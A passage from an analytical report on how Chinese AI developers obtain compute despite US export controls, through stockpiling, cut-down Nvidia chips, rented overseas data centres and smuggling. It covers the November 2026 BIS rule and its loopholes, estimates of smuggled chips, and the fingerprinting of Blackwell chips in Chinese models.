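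- **Will Washington keep to one policy for long enough?** A strategy of buying time fails if the next administration sells the chips. Frequent reversals also support Castro's claim that Chinese companies can't rely on American supplies, because even a relaxation may not last.
- **How far behind are Chinese models, and how much of the lag did the controls cause?** A long lag would not by itself vindicate the controls, because China might have trailed anyway. A short one would not condemn them if, as Allen suspects, China would otherwise have taken the lead.

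## Lawful ways round the rules: stockpiles, reduced chips and rented computing

Just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies in spring 2026 seems to have reached them without anyone breaking an American rule. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the compute of one Nvidia H100, measured by 8-bit operations per second. Chinese companies had lawfully bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers and could use about a million more in data centres abroad. Chinese chipmakers had supplied about 900,000 and smugglers about 450,000. The total could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the shares are rough.

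Chinese companies stockpiled chips before bans took effect, bought weaker chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits, and rented chips in other countries. Allen and Feith, who think the controls work where the US government enforces them, blame much of China's progress on gaps like these. Better rules could have closed the gaps sooner, since the government took a year to stop sales of the first weakened chips and four years to restrict renting.

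### Buying before the ban

An export ban stops future shipments but doesn't affect chips the buyer already owns. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s before BIS issued its first rule in October 2022. It needed no licence to buy them and had a use for them in automated trading. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 A100s would take about three months to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, and 10,000 H100s would take about one. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s before the ban, but the figure is loose because Nvidia sold the chip worldwide and didn't report how many went to China. On that estimate, High-Flyer owned about one in twenty.

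Later buyers knew that more restrictions might be coming. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. BIS banned the A800 that October. In early 2025, The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in three months. Washington stopped H20 sales that April. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts all of China's H20 imports before the ban at almost $18 billion. That total includes sales from 2024, so Nvidia can have delivered only part of the $16 billion in orders before the ban. How much buyers can stockpile therefore depends on how fast the manufacturer can deliver.

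Announcing a rule before it takes effect gives buyers a reason to order early and the seller a reason to fill their orders first. BIS understood this in 2022, when it refused to allow six months' notice. In 2023 it published its new chip rule on 17 October, to take effect on 16 November (The National Law Review, 2023). This would have given Nvidia a month to ship chips, but on 23 October BIS told the company that the new licence requirements applied to its chips immediately.

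Governments have good reasons to give notice of new controls, since companies need time to learn the rules and some goods are already at sea. Secrecy wouldn't end stockpiling, because a buyer who has watched BIS tighten the limits every autumn can guess what might come next and buy early. The threat of a control can therefore raise sales to the companies it targets.

A stock of chips ages quickly, however. An A100, released in 2020, counts as about 0.32 of an H100. The B200, which Nvidia began shipping at the end of 2024, counts as about 2.5. Speed per chip thus rose almost eightfold in four and a half years, or by about 58 per cent a year:

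(2.5 ÷ 0.32)^(1/4.5) ≈ 1.58.

At that rate, a chip that was the best on sale when bought is half as fast as the best one available about 18 months later.

Training runs have grown faster than chips have improved. McGuire put the growth in computing used for the largest runs at a factor of 4.2 a year. At that rate, a stock of chips that could complete one of the largest runs in a month would take more than four months to complete the next year's largest run, and nearly 18 months for the year after's. A company that can't add to its stock would have to find much better methods or stop competing at that scale.

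The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, observed that older chips have stayed in use for training leading models for roughly four years. But developers who can buy freely add new chips to their old ones during that time, so a Chinese company with no new supply falls behind well before the four years are up. It can still use its stockpile to run models for customers, and the chips will probably stay useful longest for that purpose.

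### Chips designed to stay within the limits

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rule with the A800 and the H800, which had the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower connections between chips. When BIS dropped its test of connection speed a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which restored the fast connections but had slower arithmetic. The table gives Nvidia's specifications, with total processing performance (TPP) as the US rules define it.

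| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Connections to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Rule or order restricting sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 80 | 2.0 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 80 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 | October 2022 |
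| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 | April 2025 |

The slower connections were a mild handicap because a chip can calculate while its data travel to other chips, so careful programmers can hide much of the delay, as DeepSeek later did when it trained on H800s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year or so before BIS banned them, or about 155,000 H100-equivalents. Their A100 purchases over the previous two years came to 62,000 H100-equivalents, so in the first year of the controls they lawfully bought about two and a half times as much Nvidia AI compute as in those two years combined. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere after ChatGPT's release, but a rule that restricted China's access should at least have kept its purchases from growing that much.

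Chip designers can build exactly to a published limit. Nvidia loses money on every feature it cuts, so it cuts only as much as the rule requires and keeps features the rule doesn't cover. BIS tried to discourage this with the lower band of its October 2023 rule, which Mondaq describes as a grey zone for chips that "contravene the original intention of the rule", but the H20 fell just below that band too.

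The H20's memory, however, was faster than the H100's, which matters most when a chip runs a finished model. To run a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, a chip must read all 70 gigabytes from memory for each small piece of text it produces. The H100 can do this about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. At about two operations per parameter, the H20 then performs only 8 trillion operations a second, less than 3 per cent of the 296 trillion 8-bit operations it can manage.

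Serving many users at once reduces the H20's advantage, because the chip can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's text, while the arithmetic grows with each user. By the same calculation, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip must also keep a record of each conversation in memory and read it back for every piece of text it generates. Long documents favour the H100, because a model has to process the whole document before it starts to answer, which is mostly arithmetic. ChinaTalk called the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference, which is fair for some services but overstated for others.

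A company training a model needs between six and seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. 10,000 H20s running at 40 per cent of full speed would take about six and a half months to complete a training run of 10^25 operations.

The value of the H20 sales to China depends on which of these uses one counts. Epoch AI converts them into about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At $18 billion, that is about $82,000 for the computing power of one H100. The manufacturer's price for an actual H100 was about $25,000, according to the smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected. For training, the H20 was therefore more than three times as expensive as the H100 for the same computing power.

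The H20 has faster memory than the H100 and cost Chinese companies half as much. By ChinaTalk's count, China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which works out at about $12,000 each. Together, those chips could read from memory as fast as about 1.8 million H100s, eight times the number that the usual conversion gives. The October 2023 rule made it slower and more expensive to train a large model on lawfully purchased chips, but it did much less to limit how many people Chinese companies could serve with the models they had.

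### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could pay to use one in somebody else's data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS guidance that export law didn't cover such a service, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Ordinary commercial renting remained lawful, but in May 2025, according to Mondaq, BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies might be unlawful if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and that a foreign company doing so might be put on the Entity List.

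The gap may have been partly deliberate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, BIS could have attached conditions about remote use to its chip export licences but had not. Leaving renting alone let American officials see some of what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud businesses, and gave Washington the option of withdrawing access later. But *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026.

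Distance does little to hinder training abroad. The chips in a cluster exchange data constantly, but they need little contact with the company's office. Engineers can deliver the training data once, start the run and bring the finished parameters home. Fudzilla's *China dodges US chip bans with Malaysian data laundering* (2025) describes engineers from a Chinese AI company who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases holding 80 terabytes of data. A finished model of 600 billion parameters at one byte each would take up 0.6 terabytes, so they would have far less data to carry home.

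Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, among other places, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. The newspaper's sources described a steady move abroad since April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20. Chinese companies that could no longer buy that chip turned to renting, which was also lawful and gave them access to better chips. These cases make it hard to believe ChinaTalk's view, published in April 2026, that the delay in signals travelling to and from China would probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs.

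According to The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025), ByteDance helped to open the first phase of a data-centre complex in the southern state of Johor in 2022, with three buildings on more than 15 hectares. Alibaba opened a data centre in Malaysia in the late 2010s to serve local customers. Many Chinese companies in Malaysia store data there for video apps and online shops with customers outside China, so a Chinese tenant isn't proof of an attempt to get round the controls.

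Other deals look more like attempts to get restricted chips. Tencent had reportedly arranged to lease 100,000 chips for five years from Oracle, an American cloud company. Oracle cancelled the lease in early November 2026 after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Some Chinese companies rented chips inside the United States. TweakTown's *Loophole*, citing The Information, reported that ByteDance was using Nvidia's best chips there through Oracle.

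### How much computing China rents

No public record gives the total computing power that Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served companies with headquarters in China, and none would say. Analysts therefore rely on reported deals, building projects and sales figures.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated an upper limit on the US computing power that China could be renting. About 20 million H100-equivalents went on sale worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting chips in China and those of companies that don't rent out computing left about 16 million, and subtracting what leading American laboratories use left 11 million. Further deductions left about 9 million that anyone could rent, which is the upper limit because it assumes that Chinese companies rented all of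 it. Reported deals came to about 670,000, and King thought the true figure was probably close to that.

The Institute for Progress made the best-known forecast before BIS acted. It expected renting to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a newspaper report, gives the underlying amounts as 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (22 per cent) and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027 (32 per cent).

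| Estimate | Period | Rented H100-equivalents | Share of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.0 million (range 0.6 to 1.8 million) | 36 per cent |
| King | May 2026 | 0.67 to 9 million, probably near the lower figure | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | 2026 | 1.0 million | 22 per cent |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | End of 2027, forecast | 2.8 million | 32 per cent |
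| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 20 per cent |

The estimates agree fairly well that China was renting about a million H100-equivalents in 2026. Their agreement gives only limited support for that figure, because the analysts relied on many of the same press reports and had to guess at what reporters missed. Estimates of the rented share of China's total computing power vary more, because they also depend on how much Chinese chip production and smuggling the analysts assume.

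Rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests. According to an estimate that ChinaTalk published after the new rule, they supply about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips. About 94 per cent of the foreign compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is in three complexes in the Malaysian state of Johor. A few inspections there could therefore cover most of the known capacity, though companies with something to hide would presumably choose places that nobody tracks.

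In November, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed to have found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. If so, these companies must have rented the chips or obtained smuggled ones, and DePue's evidence doesn't show which.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A large amount means more than 12 million TPP in total across the chips, or about 760 H100s or 330 of the faster B200s.

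The limit is low enough to prevent serious training. With 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed, a run of 10^25 operations would take more than a year, and the best models would be more advanced by then. The 100,000 chips that Tencent had planned to lease from Oracle would be more than 100 times the limit, even if they were no faster than H100s.

BIS tried to close the obvious loopholes. A company cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips between buildings that share work, because BIS counts linked data centres together. Nor can it rent through a middleman. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. A supplier gains nothing by not asking who the customers are, because BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre won't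 answer.

Unlike earlier controls, the rule also applies to chips that a foreign data centre already has. If the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence from BIS, as the National Law Review points out. Operators that were already renting chips this way when the rule took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Stockpiling chips outside China is therefore now a much less useful precaution than stockpiling them inside it.

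BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where exporters need a licence to ship to any buyer, because it thought chips sent there were especially likely to end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship to their own data centres in these countries if they file monthly reports. This lets the large American cloud companies keep operating there, but BIS must rely on them to check their customers.

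### What the rule can miss

The rule applies only to data centres abroad, so it does not cover a Chinese company renting computing power in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. BIS has few powers over that arrangement because an American cloud company that installs chips in the United States is not exporting them.

The limit also works better against training than against inference. A training run needs thousands of linked chips, but a company can serve different groups of users from unconnected sites in Brazil and Japan. BIS counts the chips at one data centre or across linked ones, so a company might stay below the limit by renting a few hundred at each of many separate sites. It would pay more and have to manage many contracts, and BIS could still argue that the sites were linked.

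The exception for "commercial recommender systems" could prove larger. McGuire called it a potential "loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". These systems choose which videos or products to show a user, and they run on the same chips as language models. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Choosing videos is a large part of ByteDance's business. BIS has limited the exception to computing that ranks, filters or suggests, and excluded computing that generates content. An inspector can't tell which kind a server is doing by looking at it, so BIS would have to examine records of what the chips were doing.

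Chips can also get through under licence. BIS will judge each application separately and has published no criteria. According to a House disclosure on 19 November, ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without deciding them. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute China rents or runs abroad, so a single decision could undo much of the rule. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no licence when the 90 days end.

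Middlemen also remain a problem, because the rule depends on what suppliers know, and a front company can lie about its owners. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, thinks some may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. The American government's case against Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under criminal investigation over diverted chips, suggests that such an arrangement can go unnoticed for a long time.

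BIS's main threat against a foreign operator that ignores it is to stop future supplies of chips. That threat is serious for a company planning to expand but weak for one content with the chips it has, although it becomes more serious with each new generation of chips. The bureau's legal position is not entirely secure either. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, and then issued the rule without them. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which the bureau now has to enforce.

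The time the rule gains depends mainly on how much renting it stops. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented compute that BIS cuts off delays the growth of its computing power for advanced training by a little over a month by the end of 2028. To gain six months, BIS would have to stop about half. The model measures when China reaches a given amount of compute, but Chinese AI models could improve faster than compute grows, through better methods or by learning from American ones.

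The first reactions suggest that the rule hurt. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* summarises reports by Reuters and Bloomberg that Zhipu AI postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. The spare capacity is better evidence, because a company may blame the rule for a delay that had other causes, but data centre owners don't want idle chips. The capacity may not stay spare if other customers or middlemen rent it.

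The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, which will help them through a shortage, while the smaller companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have no other profitable business to support them. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that training of its models would slow. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027, and Reuters reported in early December that it might move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar plans. None of the three had decided how much to move, because they wanted to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

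## Smuggling: how it works and how much there is

Chinese companies that can't lawfully buy or rent the chips they want can turn to smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly as much compute as the American AI company xAI had at the time. At the low end of the range, smuggling was a useful but secondary source of chips for China, while at the high end it supplied most of the country's AI compute. In that second case, BIS's ability to catch smugglers matters more than its decisions about licences.

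### How the trade works

Smugglers first have to divert chips from the lawful supply chain, which requires a buyer whom Nvidia or a server maker will accept. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the two methods its researchers thought most likely. In one, a shell company in a third country buys fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and re-exports them. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, order chips in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and send some of them to China. The cloud company is harder to catch because it has a data centre to show inspectors and a plausible reason to want thousands of chips.

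Some smugglers use crude disguises. American prosecutors allege that one front, a Florida company called Janford Realtor, did no property business. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s from that case. Chinese sellers told reporters that they labelled shipments as tea or toys.

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips through companies without credentials, as small items in contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of these institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

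Selling the chips inside China is legal because the restrictions are American law, so dealers can advertise and Washington can't expect help from the Chinese police. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops a month later. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. CNAS researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. Based on the stock sellers claimed, the total would come to about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers thought the data unreliable.

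A broker who called himself William arranged the sale of servers containing 2,400 H100s to a Chinese electrical appliance maker for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. That was about twice the manufacturer's price, but for training it was still cheaper than buying the same computing power in legal H20s. The order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled.

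The US government increased the incentive to smuggle chips in April 2025 by stopping sales of the H20 to China. The Financial Times found that dealers in China sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips over the next three months. The B200 was the most sought-after chip and the easiest to find, and one dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls.

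### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that it said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen. They alleged that one of them bought chips through intermediaries who posed as the real customers, and that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company.

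Epoch AI attributes 1,776 chips to Hao Global, the number that apparently reached China according to the plea agreement. At $25,000 each, they would have cost about $44 million. The $160 million figure is much larger, presumably because it includes attempted exports that failed.

The largest indictment concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The Justice Department accused several employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. The only servers that prosecutors explicitly said reached China were worth $510 million and arrived in April and May 2025. But they also alleged that the front company couldn't have stored or used everything it bought, and that brokers sent most of it to China. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. China received about 29,000 if only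 the $510 million arrived, and about 70,000 if half of the total did. All three figures depend on the prosecutors' allegations.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is suspected of smuggling chips to China because it imported many more than Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, but doesn't show that they went to China. C4ADS traced the company's complicated ownership and found that its owners may have ties to China.

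The American and Singaporean governments are investigating Megaspeed, according to UA.News' *Study finds Blackwell traces in Chinese AI models*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Nvidia says that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate and that Nvidia staff visited them. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in November 2026. BIS can list a company on reasonable suspicion, without a trial, so the listing is weaker evidence than a conviction or guilty plea.

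Singapore has also charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million, which investigators suspect they diverted. Epoch AI counts about 15,600 H100s in what appear to be the same transactions.

### From known cases to 660,000

Epoch AI started with 12 cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, which together involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involved a student with six A100s. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of the total.

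The analysts then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. They assumed that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion of hardware in the Supermicro case, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. They also reduced the figure for the whole list, treating the reports as about 80 per cent accurate.

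Next they increased the total to allow for undetected smuggling. Their middle assumption was that 25 per cent of all chip smuggling had been detected. They had no direct evidence of this share, so they based it on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. They thought chip smuggling resembled these crimes more than it resembled drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also discover earlier deals.

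The result was a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Since 530,000 × 0.25 ≈ 132,000, the analysts in effect accepted a little under half of the alleged 282,000. Holding that 132,000 fixed shows how much depends on the share detected:

total smuggled = 132,000 ÷ share detected.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,320,000 |
| 25 per cent | 530,000 |
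| 33 per cent | 400,000 |
| 60 per cent | 220,000 |
| 80 per cent | 165,000 |

Epoch AI puts the share of smuggling that is detected at 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The discrepancy affects only the low end of its estimate of total smuggling. The share is a guess, and varying it across either range changes the estimate at least sixfold.

A detection rate of 25 per cent also means that undetected smuggling is three times as large as known smuggling. That is plausible for small dealers but less so for schemes as big as those alleged at Supermicro and Megaspeed, which make up most of the known total. But both became public only after billions of dollars of hardware had changed hands. BIS had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the public learned of the charges, so officials may know of other large, undisclosed schemes.

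Epoch AI made a second estimate from the resale market, using CNAS's method of multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of both ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. The analysts thought that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and that Chinese companies arrange the rest themselves. Including the rest raises the estimate to about 146,000.

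A few very large dealers could push the total much higher, so the analysts allowed for bigger sales during the H20 ban, when Gate of the Era was active. This second method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

To combine the two estimates, the analysts simulated each many times and averaged the results, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. This produced the median of 660,000 and the 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is closer to the resale estimate, even though that estimate has less weight, because both methods sometimes produce very high totals, and averaging them in raises the median.

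Averaging the two methods also narrows the range, because a high result from one often coincides with a low result from the other. But both rely partly on the same press interviews with dealers, so the same mistake could affect both, in which case the narrower range would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

### How the estimates compare

CNAS estimated that a median of about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On that estimate, smuggling supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, though the share could have been from 1 to 40 per cent. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025.

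| Estimate | 2024 (H100-equivalents) | 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Total (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, based on CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, although many of the chips in CNAS's model were slower A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed 280,000 chips to ChinaTalk's 216,000, with more of them from the faster Blackwell generation.

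The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on CNAS's work. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median of 240,000 by 30 per cent to account for the Supermicro charges after they became public.

C4ADS could document only a tiny fraction of the estimated flows. The universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The 50 shipments through other Asian countries were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy about 540 chips at $25,000 each. Together that makes roughly 600 chips, or one for every 780 of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates. C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low, because it searched only some of the available records and counted only chips that the documents named. The larger estimates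 could still be right, but they rest largely on inference.

Trade statistics suggest that the true figure is well above what C4ADS found. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports that in September 2026 Epoch AI found Malaysian trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through the country between April 2024 and June 2025. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, that would be nearly 100,000 chips. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* reports a higher estimate from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power has reached China, which could mean up to 1.5 million chips.

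Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips is more than ten times the few tens of thousands that Amodei expected to leak. But the chips are split among many buyers, and a typical dealer's order of a few hundred is more useful for running models than for training the largest ones. ChinaTalk also points out that Nvidia won't service large clusters of smuggled chips, though Chinese engineers may be able to repair them.

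The large schemes matter more for training, because a front company can order thousands of identical chips at once. They should also be easier to police, because only a few server makers can fill such orders. If two schemes carried most of the known trade, and smugglers couldn't easily have replaced them, catching them early would have prevented much of it. That would support Allen's view that better enforcement could make a real difference.

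### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Several people had accused Chinese developers of training on banned Blackwell chips before anyone published technical evidence. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to unnamed sources, smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, waited for the installations to pass inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. DeepSeek bought about 2,000 chips, according to the report. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched".

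In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, as The Decoder reported. The official believed the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, but wouldn't say how DeepSeek had obtained them. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department answered Reuters. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand.

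Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue looked for evidence in Chinese AI models. He published the results on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Six models that four companies had released since April contained patterns that matched Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched the Hopper generation.

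DePue's method depends on how developers prepare a model for training. Software first fills the model's parameters with random-looking starting values. It generates them from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The chip divides this work among many small workers, called threads. PyTorch, the software most developers use, sets the number of threads according to how many processing units the chip has. Each unit can run 2,048 threads, so the totals are:

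- Hopper chips, with 132 units: 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads
- B200 and B300, with 148 units: 148 × 2,048 = 303,104 threads
- GB200 and GB300, with 152 units: 152 × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

The number of threads determines where each value goes. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first thread fills positions 1, 49 and 97 when there are 48 threads, but positions 1, 41 and 81 when there are 40. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers in different places on different chips.

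Training changes most of a model's starting values, but some survive. For instance, a model has parameters for every symbol it might read, and those for symbols that never appear in the training data can keep their exact starting values. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that would produce the surviving values, then tested the best candidates on values he had left out of the search.

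A search that large will find some matches by accident. DePue calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations from what random variation usually produces. The best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations away. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time.

DePue then ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of values he had selected from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another 16 were very similar, and training had partly changed the other 8, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the study. An H100 couldn't reproduce the V4-Flash values, but it reproduced all 57,344 surviving values from the older DeepSeek-V3, which the B300 couldn't. Changing the seed by one eliminated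 the matches.

| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a real Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | 445 of 469 rows identical |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | All 13 rows matched |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | None reported |
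| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

The only other explanation DePue found was the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, which produces the same layouts when only 148 or 152 of its 304 processing units are active. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from small differences in how the two companies' chips do arithmetic. Of 377 surviving values that would differ between the chips, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't tell the chips apart for the other five models, but thought AMD very unlikely because a developer would have had to switch off the same unusual number of units throughout a cluster. Even then, the hardware would have been restricted, because the United States also controls exports of the MI300X to China.

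There is strong evidence that Blackwell chips created these models' starting values. It is less certain that they also did the training, because a developer can create the starting values on one cluster and train the model on another. DePue wrote that the finding "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". Moonshot built K3.1-Pro from K3, so K3.1-Pro may have inherited its marks from K3, and at most five of the six models were trained from scratch.

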